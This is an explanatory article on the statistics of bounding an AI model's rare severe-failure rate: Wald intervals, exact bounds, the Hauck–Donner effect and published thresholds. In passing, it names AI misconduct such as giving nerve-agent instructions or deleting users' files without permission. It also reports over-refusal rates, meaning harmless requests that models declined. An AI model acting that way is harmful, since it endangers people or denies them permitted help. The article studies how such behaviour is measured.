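# Wald tests, the Hauck–Donner effect and claims that an AI model's severe failures are rarer than a threshold

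## What does it mean to claim that severe failures are rarer than a threshold?

Before a company releases an AI model, its staff and outside evaluators test the model many times and count how often it does something seriously harmful, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent or deleting a user's files without permission. Most current models do this rarely, so a test of two thousand requests may produce one or two such failures, or none. The developer may then report that the failure rate is very low or that it is below a stated limit.

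Wald tests and Wald intervals, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, are the usual way to check whether the count supports the report. They work well for proportions near the middle of the scale but badly for proportions near zero, where a safety tester hopes the failure rate will be. On the probability scale, a Wald interval can have zero width after a test with no failures, as if the failure rate were known exactly. On the log-odds scale, which logistic regression uses, a result with fewer failures can be less statistically significant, which is called the Hauck–Donner effect. To see why these problems arise, we first need to state exactly what the developer is claiming.

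### Trials, failure rates and the prompts behind them

A severe failure is an output or action that is seriously harmful under a stated rule. A trial is one run of the test, which either shows a severe failure or does not. The failure rate, p, is the probability that a trial sampled by a stated method shows a severe failure. The developer claims that p is below a threshold, p0.

Suppose a developer runs 2,000 trials and wants to claim a failure rate below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the trials would produce 20 failures on average. This expected count at the threshold, n times p0, is often a better guide to the strength of a test than the number of trials alone.

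The same test can yield two different failure rates, depending on what counts as a trial. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers put 328 prompts to the model and sampled five responses to each, for a total of 1,640. Four prompts produced a response that they judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the trial is a prompt, there were 4 failures in 328 trials, or 1.2%. If the trial is a response, outsiders cannot calculate the rate, because the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A claim about everyday use would need the second rate, because users receive responses. Kaur adds that when an expert attacker sends a hundred probes, adapting each to the previous reply, the whole campaign is one trial.

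A failure rate also depends on the population of prompts. Kaur points out that the rate is not a property of the model alone, because it changes when testers change how they elicit harmful behaviour, score responses or sample prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 publication from the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions from performance on the wider universe of similar questions. A developer who says "below 1%" nearly always means the rate over a wider population than the 2,000 prompts tested. The claim then treats those prompts as a random sample from that population, so the developer should say what the population is.

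### What chance alone would produce

Assume for now that the trials are independent and that each has the same probability p of failure. The prompts themselves may differ a great deal. If testers draw each one afresh from the population, p is simply the average over that population. The number of failures then follows the binomial distribution, and the probability of exactly k failures in n trials is

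C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k trials fail. For k = 0 the formula shrinks to (1 − p)^n: every one of the n trials has to come out clean, and each does so with probability 1 − p.

When p is small and n is large, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same answers as the binomial and needs only the expected count, np. The probability of a clean record becomes e^(−np), where e is about 2.718. In the running example, a model with a true failure rate of 1% would have a clean record in about two of every billion sets of 2,000 trials (1.9 by the binomial formula, 2.1 by the Poisson). A model with a true rate of 0.1% has an expected count of 2 and would have a clean record 13.5% of the time. A clean record in 2,000 trials is therefore very strong evidence against a rate of 1% but weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%.

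Smaller tests are more likely to miss rare failures. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on average once in a thousand trials has a 59.4% chance of no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests.

When the count is fixed and p varies, the same formula is called the likelihood. It gives the probability of the observed count under each candidate rate. It peaks at the observed proportion, k/n, which is why k/n serves as the estimate of p. After a test with no failures, the likelihood is (1 − p)^n, which is highest at p = 0 and falls as p grows. The likelihood of a rate differs from the probability that the rate is the true one, which also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

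The standard error measures how much the estimate varies from one run of the test to the next. For a proportion it equals the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true failure rate and n is the number of trials. At a true rate of 1% and 2,000 trials, it is 0.22 percentage points, or about 4.4 failures either side of the expected 20. Since p is unknown, testers usually substitute the observed proportion, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains. Several recent papers on language-model testing recommend or use error bars based on this substitution. If the observed proportion is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, however few trials were run.

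### The claim as a one-sided test

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the data may or may not give grounds to reject. To support a threshold claim, the developer has to reject the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above p0. The test is one-sided because only a low failure count supports the claim.

If the null hypothesis were that the model is safe enough, a developer could pass by testing very little, because a few trials rarely give grounds to reject any hypothesis. A model with a 5% failure rate has a 60% chance of getting through ten trials without a failure. When the burden of proof is on the developer, a small test fails to support the claim that the model is safe enough. This leaves the question open and is not evidence that the failure rate is too high.

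The p-value is the probability of a count no higher than the observed one if the rate were exactly p0. The null hypothesis also includes every rate above p0, but a low count is even less probable at those rates, so a count low enough to reject p0 is low enough to reject them all. By convention, the developer rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is under 5%.

With 2,000 trials and a threshold of 1%, a record with no failures passes easily, and one with several failures can pass too. If the true rate were 1%, there would be 12 or fewer failures 3.8% of the time and 13 or fewer 6.5% of the time, so 12 is the highest count at which the developer may reject.

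### Why the test and the upper bound agree

Many reports give an upper bound on the failure rate instead of a p-value. The bound here is a one-sided 95% upper confidence limit, and it comes from the same calculation as the p-value. If k is the observed number of failures, the probability of seeing k or fewer falls as the assumed failure rate rises, and the upper bound is the rate at which that probability reaches 5%. The 5% test rejects every rate above the bound, because the probability of k or fewer failures is below 5% there, and it rejects no rate below the bound. The p-value at p0 is therefore under 5% exactly when the upper bound is under p0.

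If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 2,000 trials, this is 0.15%. If there are one or more failures, a computer can solve for the bound numerically.

| Failures in 2,000 trials | Estimated rate | p-value at a threshold of 1% | Upper bound | Rates of 1% and above ruled out? |
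|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.000000002 | 0.15% | Yes |
| 12 | 0.60% | 0.038 | 0.97% | Yes |
| 13 | 0.65% | 0.065 | 1.03% | No |
| 19 | 0.95% | 0.47 | 1.39% | No |

This construction is called the Clopper–Pearson bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a language model's probability of harmful output, and notes that the matching lower bound is zero when testers find no harmful samples. Tests that find no failures can therefore give an upper bound on the failure rate, but they cannot show that the rate is above zero.

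The agreement between test and bound holds only if both use the same method and put the same probability in the same tail. Bowyer and colleagues describe the correspondence for two-sided tests, where a 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, and note that one-sided tests need an adjustment. With 12 failures in 2,000 trials, the one-sided bound is 0.97%, which is under the threshold, but the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 1.05%, which is over it. A report that gives an upper limit should therefore state whether it is a one-sided bound or the upper end of a two-sided interval.

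The "95%" describes the procedure's coverage, which is the proportion of repeated tests in which the interval or bound contains the true rate. A 95% bound should have coverage of at least 95% whatever the true rate is. If the true rate in the example were 1%, the bound would fall below it only when the count was 12 or less, which happens in 3.8% of repeats, so coverage would be 96.2%. This does not mean that a particular computed bound has a 95% probability of lying above the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read confidence intervals this way, although the reading fits only a Bayesian credible interval, which starts from a prior distribution over possible rates.

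### Three statements that reports run together

"The tests showed no failures" describes the sample. It is just as true after 10 trials as after 10,000.

"The estimated rate is below p0" means that k/n is less than the threshold. In the running example, this is true for any count up to 19. A model with a true rate of exactly 1% would show 19 or fewer failures in 47% of tests, and in those tests a developer who relied on this comparison would wrongly conclude that the true rate is below the threshold.

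"The data rule out rates of p0 and above" means that the upper bound is below p0. Of these statements, only this one amounts to the claim in the heading. It can be false even when a test finds no failures. One hundred trials without a failure give an estimate of 0%, but the upper bound is 3%, and a model with a 1% failure rate would get the same result 37% of the time. The statement can also be true when failures did occur, as with 12 in 2,000 trials.

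*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) has a well-worded example of such a claim, though from engineering rather than safety. The system it tested translated plain-language descriptions into a formal modelling language, and all 604 test cases ended without errors. The paper reports that count, gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and limits the claim to cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and models as the test. Kaur likewise says that AI laboratories should state the upper bound when that is all a test supports, rather than report that they saw no harmful outputs.

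Bounding one model's failure rate can also be confused with comparing two models. The claim "below 1%" compares a model's rate with a fixed number, while "half as many failures as the previous version" compares it with another model's rate, which is uncertain too. The null hypothesis for the second claim is that the two rates are equal. Neither claim implies the other. For example, a model may fail half as often as its predecessor and still fail 5% of the time. The comparison usually takes far more data. Kaur finds that with 520 prompts per model, a tester has only a 22.6% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. By contrast, observing no failures on the same 520 prompts bounds one model's rate at 0.57%.

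### Published thresholds

Some public documents set numerical limits on failure rates, though few of these limits concern severe failures alone. One comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies, academics and civil-society groups that runs a safety benchmark for chatbots. *AILuminate* (2025), the technical paper on the benchmark, sets out five grades. The top grade, "Excellent", requires that no more than 0.1% of a system's responses violate the benchmark's rules. The other four depend on the ratio between the system's score and that of a reference system. MLCommons still listed the 0.1% figure on its benchmark page in 2026.

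The grade depends on the point estimate, which is violating responses divided by all responses. The paper calculates error bands for mistakes by the automated grader and notes that a band may span several grades, but the bands do not affect the grade. How much this matters depends on the size of the test. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test has 12,000 hidden prompts per language, so 0.1% is 12 violating responses. A system with 12 would have an upper bound of 0.16%. It could have no more than 6 if the bound were to be under 0.1%.

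The same scale applies to each of the 12 hazard categories, which have 1,000 prompts each, and the gap is wider there. A system with no violating responses in a category earns "Excellent", but the upper bound on its violation rate is 0.3%, three times the 0.1% limit. No result on 1,000 prompts could bring that bound below the limit.

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets a much looser limit on a much broader class of failures. It has been in force since 1 November 2025 and requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, which range from incitement to subvert state power to answers that are merely unhelpful. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a bank of at least 2,000. In a separate check on at least 300 questions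 that the model ought to refuse, it must refuse at least 95%.

Both requirements again limit the point estimate, since the tester compares the sampled rate with 90% or 95% without computing an interval or bound. A service with exactly 100 bad outputs in 1,000 complies. If those questions represent a wider population, the upper bound on the service's failure rate in that population is 11.7%. To rule out a rate of 10% or more there, the service could have at most 84 bad outputs.

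Company policies can be even vaguer. In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI made deployment conditional on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. As quoted in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the condition specifies neither a number of queries nor a confidence level. A model that answered 1 of 21 queries would meet it on the point estimate, even though the upper bound on its true answer rate would be about 21%.

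## Why do Wald error bars fail when failures are few or absent?

A limit on the observed failure rate does not account for chance, so a careful tester adds an error bar, usually a Wald interval. The Wald interval fails near zero because of how its formula is derived.

### From a standard error to an interval

Statisticians write the estimated failure rate, k/n, as p̂ ("p-hat"). Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). By the central limit theorem, the distribution of p̂ approaches a normal (bell-shaped) curve as n grows. A normal variable lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time, so in about 95% of tests

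−1.96 ≤ (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n) ≤ 1.96.

Putting p̂ in place of the unknown p under the square root and rearranging the inequality gives the 95% Wald interval:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

Other confidence levels use a different multiplier, written z. For a one-sided 95% upper bound, z is 1.645.

The Wald interval treats the distribution of p̂ as normal and assumes that p̂ is close enough to p to give the right standard error. Both approximations are excellent with 1,000 failures in 2,000 trials, where the interval runs from 47.8% to 52.2%. When failures are rare, both are poor and the errors compound. If a test happens to produce too few failures, the estimate is too low, which shrinks the standard error, so the tests that understate the failure rate most have the shortest error bars.

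### No failures, no width

When no failures are observed, the estimated standard error is zero, so the Wald interval is [0, 0] whether there were ten trials or a million. Taken literally, this interval would mean that the model never fails, even after only ten trials. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after ten trials with no failures is 26%.

Small refinements of the formula make no difference. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, or replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger multiplier from Student's t distribution, but any multiple of zero is zero. The matching Wald test divides the distance between p̂ and the threshold by the standard error, which here means dividing by zero. A program may stop with an error or return an infinite test statistic, and a developer who accepted the infinite value could reject any threshold at all, even one in a billion. (On the log-odds scale the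 estimate itself becomes infinite, which causes a different problem.)

### Limits below zero

With one or two failures, the Wald interval has some width, but its lower end is below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate. The table compares Wald intervals with two-sided Clopper–Pearson intervals.

| Failures in 2,000 trials | 95% Wald interval | 95% Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.18% |
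| 1 | −0.05% to 0.15% | 0.001% to 0.28% |
| 2 | −0.04% to 0.24% | 0.01% to 0.36% |
| 3 | −0.02% to 0.32% | 0.03% to 0.44% |
| 4 | 0.004% to 0.40% | 0.05% to 0.51% |

According to Bowyer and colleagues, the lower limit is negative when p̂ is below 1/(1 + n/z²). At the 95% level, in any test of 14 or more trials, this happens with one, two or three failures but not with four or more.

Many analysts cut the Wald interval off at zero to remove negative failure rates. But a safety claim depends on the upper end, which is still too low. The Wald interval extends equally far on either side of the estimate, although after one failure in 2,000 trials the true rate could be much further above the estimate of 0.05% than below it. In this case, the upper end of the Wald interval is 0.15%, while that of the exact interval is 0.28%.

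Both faults occur in real evaluations. On a 20-question tool-use benchmark from the software company LangChain, Bowyer and colleagues found that some Wald intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

### How often the interval contains the true rate

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.05% and a developer runs 2,000 trials, so the expected number of failures is one. The probability of seeing no failures is 0.9995^2000, or 37%. When that happens, the Wald interval is [0, 0], which excludes the true rate. Counts of one to five give intervals that include it, and higher counts almost never occur. The interval therefore contains the true rate in only about 63% of such tests.

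The same figure holds for a rate of 1% in 100 trials or one in a million in a million trials, because the chance of seeing no failures is about 37% whenever the expected count is one. A higher confidence level does not help. A 99.9% Wald interval uses a multiplier of 3.29 instead of 1.96, but it still has zero width when there are no failures, so its coverage is also about 63%.

Exact binomial probabilities give the coverage at other rates:

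| True failure rate | Expected failures in 2,000 trials | Tests with no failures | Coverage of the 95% Wald interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.025% | 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| 0.05% | 1 | 37% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 14% | 86% |
| 0.145% | 2.9 | 5% | 94% |
| 0.15% | 3 | 5% | 80% |
| 0.25% | 5 | 0.7% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 10 | under 0.01% | 93% |
| 1% | 20 | practically none | 95% |

Coverage rises unevenly with the true rate. It drops from 94% to 80% when the true rate goes from 0.145% to 0.15%, a difference that no tester could detect. This happens because failures come in whole numbers. One failure gives an interval that ends at 0.148%, which includes 0.145% but not 0.15%. When the true rate is 0.15%, about 15% of tests have exactly one failure, and all of their intervals miss the true rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) cites a 1998 paper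 by the statisticians Alan Agresti and Brent Coull for the finding that Wald intervals are poor and erratic when a proportion is very high or very low.

The misses also fall mainly on the side that makes a model look safer than it is. At ten expected failures, the Wald interval lies entirely below the true rate in about 6.7% of tests and entirely above it in 0.7%, instead of the intended 2.5% each. Even at 20 expected failures, where total coverage is close to 95%, the figures are 3.8% and 1.3%.

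### Why resampling does not help

The bootstrap can seem to avoid these problems because it needs neither a normal curve nor a formula for the standard error. The tester draws n outcomes at random, with replacement, from the n recorded ones and calculates the failure rate in the new sample. After thousands of repeats, the range of the middle 95% of these rates is the percentile bootstrap interval.

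If the original record contains no failures, no resample can contain one, so every resampled rate is zero and the interval is again [0, 0]. More resamples cannot change this. The bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap uses different percentiles of the resampled rates, but it gives the same interval because every percentile is zero.

With one failure in 2,000 trials, a bootstrap resample may include that failure several times or not at all. The number of copies roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, and its middle 95% runs from zero to three. This gives an interval from 0% to 0.15%. The lower end is no longer negative, but the upper end is almost the same as the Wald interval's. When one failure is expected, the bootstrap's coverage also cannot exceed 63%.

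Anglin proposes adding a few invented outcomes, half successes and half failures, before resampling. For 2,000 trials with no failures, adding one of each gives an upper limit of about 0.15% and adding two of each gives about 0.25%, compared with 0.18% for the exact interval. This keeps the interval from collapsing to zero width, but when there are no real failures, the width comes entirely from the invented ones.

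### What the simulations measured

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 language-model evaluations to measure coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated the experiment five times with new random draws. At 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short, while Bayesian intervals and the Wilson interval, which comes from the score test, stayed close to the stated level.

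The 2.5-point shortfall understates the problem for rare failures, because 92.5% is an average over all possible rates, and most of them are far from zero. Only 1% of the simulated models would have a failure rate below 1%. When every rate is equally likely, so is every count from 0 to 100, and only 2 of those 101 counts (no failures and all failures) give an interval of zero width. Those two counts account for about 2 of the 7.5 percentage points of misses. At a true failure rate of 1%, 37% of tests of that size would give the zero-width interval, and coverage would be 63%. At a true rate of 0.1%, coverage would be about 10%.

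Anglin instead simulated text classifiers with fixed rates, varying the sample size from 10 to 250 and the true proportion from 50% to 95%. The Wald interval and the basic percentile bootstrap were the least accurate methods, with coverage sometimes far below 95%. Recall is the share of real cases that a classifier finds, so a classifier with 95% recall misses 5% of them. At that level, her samples had between 0.5 and 12.5 expected misses. Most safety tests concern much lower failure rates, but their expected failure counts are often similar.

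In one of her examples, the error shrinks as misses accumulate. With 88% recall on 30 cases, or about four misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 23.7% with the Wald interval and 28.1% with the Wilson interval. With the same recall on 300 cases, or 36 misses, the limits are 15.7% and 16.2%.

The software package evalstats follows this kind of advice by choosing a method to suit the data, and it reports no statistics below 15 items. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, describes the simulations behind the package and warns against bootstrap intervals in evaluations with fewer than 100 items. He also considers approximations like the Wald interval unrealistic for the small, custom-made test sets that many developers use. The cut-offs of 15 and 100 items are sensible for ordinary pass rates, but a test for severe failures can exceed both and still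 have unreliable Wald error bars, as happens when 2,000 trials produce no failures.

### Does a large test solve the problem?

Supporters of normal-theory error bars can reply that serious evaluations are large, which is a good defense for most benchmarks. If a model answers 80% of 2,000 questions correctly, there are 400 wrong answers and the Wald interval is accurate. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the formula is appropriate for benchmarks with thousands of examples, and they list Miller (2024) and the 2024 paper on Meta's Llama 3 models among the works that recommend or use it.

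The central limit theorem guarantees that the normal approximation improves as n grows, but only if the failure rate p stays fixed, and the n needed depends on p. The skewness of the failure count, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a normal curve, equals (1 − 2p)/√(np(1 − p)). When p is small, this is close to 1/√(np), which depends only on the expected number of failures, np. The skewness is about 1 with one expected failure, whether the test has a hundred trials or a million, and about 0.22 with 20 expected failures.

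Suppose a developer runs 2,000 trials and claims that the failure rate is below 1% whenever the one-sided Wald upper bound is below 1%. The developer can make this claim with up to 13 failures, one more than the exact test allows. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass 6.5% of the time, slightly more often than the intended 5%.

If the threshold is 0.15%, a model exactly at the threshold would have three expected failures in 2,000 trials. One failure gives a Wald upper bound of 0.13%, so the Wald method would accept the developer's claim with zero or one failures, and this model would pass 20% of the time. The exact test accepts the claim only if there are no failures, which keeps the error rate just under 5%. At a threshold of 0.05%, the Wald method still accepts the claim if there are no failures, which happens 37% of the time for a model at that threshold. Under the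 exact test, no result from 2,000 trials could support the claim.

The reply holds when failures are numerous, but large safety tests often have very few. Developers also tend to divide a large test into categories. Bowyer and colleagues note that each sub-task needs its own analysis and is usually much smaller than the full benchmark. A safety suite with thousands of prompts may have only a few hundred on each type of harm.

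### Error bars in a recent system card

AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Many of the card's results are close to 0% or 100%. Anthropic has since upgraded both to version 5.2, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the newer card.

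In its child-safety tests, Anthropic measured how often the model avoided helping with harmful requests. Fable 5.1 scored 99.90% (± 0.15%) without a system prompt, a range that extends to 100.05%. On claude.ai it scored 99.98% (± 0.05%), which extends to 100.03%. Three earlier models in the same table, Opus 5, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, scored 100%. Anthropic printed no error bars for those scores or for scores of 0%, such as the share of harmless requests that Fable 5.1 refused.

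Anthropic gives no formula beside these margins and refers readers to the Claude Opus 5 card for most of its methods. We can check the margins for the elections test because Anthropic reports that it used 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% (± 0.66%) on the harmful prompts, which corresponds to one failure in 300. Fable 5, in the claude.ai version, refused 0.67% (± 0.93%) of the harmless prompts, or two in 300. The basic Wald formula gives margins of 0.65 and 0.92 points. Using n − 1 in the standard error and a multiplier from Student's t distribution gives 0.66 and 0.93, which match the printed margins. This is consistent with a Wald-type interval but does not prove that Anthropic used one.

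Whatever formula produced it, the margin of error for Mythos 5.1 understates how high the failure rate could be. It implies a rate of at most 0.99%, while the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval for one failure in 300 extends to 1.84%. Fable 5 had no failures on the harmful election prompts, and its score is given as 100% with no margin of error. The one-sided upper bound on its failure rate is 0.99%, if the 300 prompts are independent draws from a wider population. A reader who saw only the table could easily conclude that, of the two results, only Fable 5's was certain.

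The uncertainty is greater in tests that use whole conversations. In conversations about suicide and self-harm on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 94% (± 7%) of the time. Fable 5 did so 100% of the time, again with no margin. A Wald margin of 7 points at 94% corresponds to roughly 40 to 50 independent conversations. If Fable 5 was tested on 50, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 5.8%.

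These scores count more than severe failures. Anthropic describes its grading of single-turn harmful requests as deliberately conservative, and graders flagged many responses that discouraged the harmful activity but included some procedural detail. Anthropic also reports more statistics than most. Arawjo cites a finding that only 16% of over 400 published benchmark papers report any. Omitting the error bar at 100% is arguably better than printing "± 0%", which would be false, but it gives readers no measure of uncertainty for the best-looking scores.

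Readers can use the margins to spot results based on very few failures. For a small failure rate, a 95% Wald margin is about 1.96/√k times the estimated rate, where k is the number of failures, so a margin larger than the estimated rate means there were at most three failures. The child-safety score of 99.90% has an estimated failure rate of 0.10% and a margin of 0.15 points. If that is a Wald margin for independent prompts, the score is based on at most three failures.

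## Why can fewer failures make a Wald test less significant?

An analyst can avoid error bars that run below zero by switching to the log-odds scale. The log-odds of a failure rate p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is 0 at a rate of 50% and −4.60 at 1%, and it falls without limit as the rate approaches zero. Every interval on this scale converts back to failure rates between 0% and 100%. Logistic regression, the usual method for relating a yes-or-no outcome to its possible causes, also works on this scale, and its software normally prints a Wald test for each coefficient.

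Hauck and Donner (1977), in *Wald's Test as Applied to Hypotheses in Logit Analysis*, showed that the Wald statistic can shrink towards zero as the estimate moves away from the null value. A result further from the null hypothesis can therefore be less significant, even though it should be stronger evidence against the null.

### The 1977 example

The example has two groups of 100. In the first group, 25 members experience some event. In the second, the number of events, R, varies. The null hypothesis is that the event is equally likely in both groups. Logistic regression measures the difference by the log odds ratio, which is the log-odds in the second group minus the log-odds in the first. Its estimated standard error is

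√(1/25 + 1/75 + 1/R + 1/(100 − R)),

and the Wald statistic is the log odds ratio divided by this standard error.

*On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) tracks the Wald statistic across the range of R and compares it with the likelihood-ratio statistic, which measures how much more probable the data are at the best estimates than under the null hypothesis. The table gives the square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic, which is on the same scale as the Wald statistic.

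| Events in the second group | Log odds ratio | Standard error | Wald statistic | Likelihood-ratio statistic (square root) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.10 | 0.31 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| 75 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 6.73 | 7.23 |
| 91 | 3.41 | 0.42 | 8.15 | 9.96 |
| 95 | 4.04 | 0.51 | 7.87 | 10.82 |
| 99 | 5.69 | 1.03 | 5.52 | 11.91 |

The Wald statistic peaks at 91 events and then falls. By this measure, the evidence for a difference is weaker when the two groups have 99 and 25 events in 100 than when they have 75 and 25. The likelihood-ratio statistic keeps rising. Yee proves that it must, because its curve bends upwards everywhere and is lowest where the two groups are equal.

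The same thing happens at the other end of the range, which more closely resembles a safety test. As the number of events in the second group falls from three to two to one, the absolute value of the Wald statistic falls from 3.77 to 3.72 to 3.39, while the square root of the likelihood-ratio statistic rises from 4.75 to 5.12 to 5.56.

### How the standard error outruns the distance

The cause is easier to see in a threshold claim, which involves only one model. The test compares the model's estimated log-odds of severe failure with the log-odds of the threshold, p0.

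Near zero, a small change in the failure rate produces a large change in the log-odds. To convert a standard error from the probability scale to the log-odds scale, we divide it by p(1 − p). The standard error of the estimated log-odds is therefore

1/√(n × p̂(1 − p̂)),

which is close to 1/√x when x, the number of failures, is a small part of the n trials. With 100 failures the standard error is about 0.1. With one failure it is about 1, which means that the failure rate is uncertain by a factor of almost three in either direction.

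If the number of failures halves, the estimated log-odds moves about 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) further from the threshold, and the standard error grows by 41%. The Wald statistic gets larger if the distance was 1, because it rises by 69% to 1.69, but smaller if the distance was 3, because it rises by only 23% to 3.69.

The Hauck–Donner effect comes from estimating the standard error at the observed failure rate. Mantel (1987) gave this explanation in *Understanding Wald's Test for Exponential Families* and illustrated it using models with one unknown parameter. A standard error calculated at the null value would not change with the estimate, and R Documentation's *Wald Test Statistics Evaluated at the Null Values* describes a version of the test that avoids the effect this way. Most regression software calculates the standard error at the estimate.

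### Where the statistic turns

Let μ0 be the expected count at the threshold, n × p0. When both the estimated rate and the threshold are small, the distance between their log-odds is close to ln(x/μ0). Dividing by the standard error, 1/√x, gives

Wald statistic ≈ √x × ln(x/μ0).

The statistic is negative when there are fewer failures than μ0, and at the 5% level the developer needs it to be −1.645 or lower. Its size is √x × ln(μ0/x). The slope of this expression with respect to x is

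(ln(μ0/x) − 2) / (2√x),

which is zero when ln(μ0/x) = 2. The size therefore peaks at x = μ0/e², or about 0.135μ0, and the peak height is 2√μ0/e, or about 0.74√μ0. Below that count, the size falls towards zero, because √x shrinks faster than the logarithm grows.

The peak reaches 1.645 only if μ0 is at least 5.0. Because failures come in whole numbers, the practical minimum is 5.2, where a test with exactly one failure just passes. An exact test can reject the null hypothesis with no failures once μ0 reaches 3.0, because a model at the threshold would then have no failures less than 5% of the time. When μ0 is between 3.0 and 5.2, no result can support the claim if the developer uses the log-odds Wald test. For example, with 2,000 trials and a threshold of 0.2%, μ0 is 4. A model at the threshold would have no failures only 1.8% of the time, but the largest Wald statistic that any whole number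 of failures below μ0 can produce is 1.39.

Running more trials raises the peak but leaves the turning point at about one-seventh of the threshold. With 200,000 trials and a threshold of 1%, μ0 is 2,000, and even a single failure gives a statistic of about −7.6. This is still smaller in magnitude than the statistic for 100 failures, but both are significant at any ordinary level.

### Three failures against one in 2,000 trials

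The running example has 2,000 trials and a threshold of 1%, so μ0 is 20 and the peak is at 2.7 failures. The next table uses the full log-odds formula instead of the approximation, and its last column gives the exact binomial p-value.

| Failures | Distance in log-odds | Standard error | Log-odds Wald statistic | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.51 | 0.29 | −1.78 | 0.038 |
| 5 | −1.39 | 0.45 | −3.11 | 0.00007 |
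| 3 | −1.91 | 0.58 | −3.30 | 0.000003 |
| 2 | −2.31 | 0.71 | −3.27 | 0.0000004 |
| 1 | −3.01 | 1.00 | −3.00 | 0.00000004 |
| 0 | infinite | infinite | undefined | 0.000000002 |

Three failures give a Wald statistic of −3.30 and a p-value of 0.0005, while one failure gives −3.00 and 0.0013. Yet one failure is much stronger evidence that the rate is below 1%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would have three or fewer failures about three times in a million, but one or none only about four times in a hundred million. The Wald p-values are therefore in the wrong order, and both are far too large.

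With no failures, the estimated log-odds is minus infinity and its standard error is infinite, so the Wald statistic is undefined. As Di Caterina and Kosmidis (2017) explain in *Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters*, the statistic is then taken as zero, its limiting value, and the test accepts every null value. Under this test, 2,000 trials without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 1%, 50% or 99%. Regression software usually stops at a large finite estimate with an enormous standard error, which gives a p-value close to 1, as *Overlapped We Stand, Separated We Fall* (2026) notes.

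The upper bound on the failure rate can also rise when there are fewer failures. For a developer who finds one failure in 2,000 trials, the log-odds Wald method gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.26%, fairly close to the exact bound of 0.24%, but for a developer who finds none in the same number of trials, it gives 100%.

Di Caterina and Kosmidis give a one-sample example with 32 trials and a null value of 50%. They count successes, but the arithmetic is the same for failures. With 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 failures, the absolute value of the Wald statistic is 3.640, 3.741, 3.708, 3.380 and 0. They propose subtracting an estimate of the statistic's bias, which changes the first four values to 3.770, 3.913, 3.955 and 3.816. The corrected statistic peaks at two failures instead of three, so the correction delays the fall but doesn't prevent it. With no failures, the corrected statistic is infinite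 and the test would reject every null value, so they also set it to zero in their comparisons.

Many analysts instead add half a failure and half a success to the data, which keeps the estimate finite. In the running example, this gives a clean record a statistic of −2.61, which passes at the 5% level. But one failure gives −3.18 and two give −3.30, so the result still becomes more significant as failures rise from zero to two. A clean record also cannot pass until μ0 is about 5.1, whereas it passes the exact test at 3.0.

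### Safer models pass less often

At the 5% level, the log-odds Wald test in the running example accepts the developer's claim after 1 to 12 failures. The exact test accepts it after 0 to 12. The two disagree only about the clean record, which may seem a small fault. But the safer the model, the more often its record is clean:

| True failure rate | Average failures in 2,000 trials | Chance of passing the log-odds Wald test | Chance of passing the exact test |
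|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10 | 79% | 79% |
| 0.25% | 5 | 99% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 86% | practically 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 18% | practically 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.02 | 2% | practically 100% |

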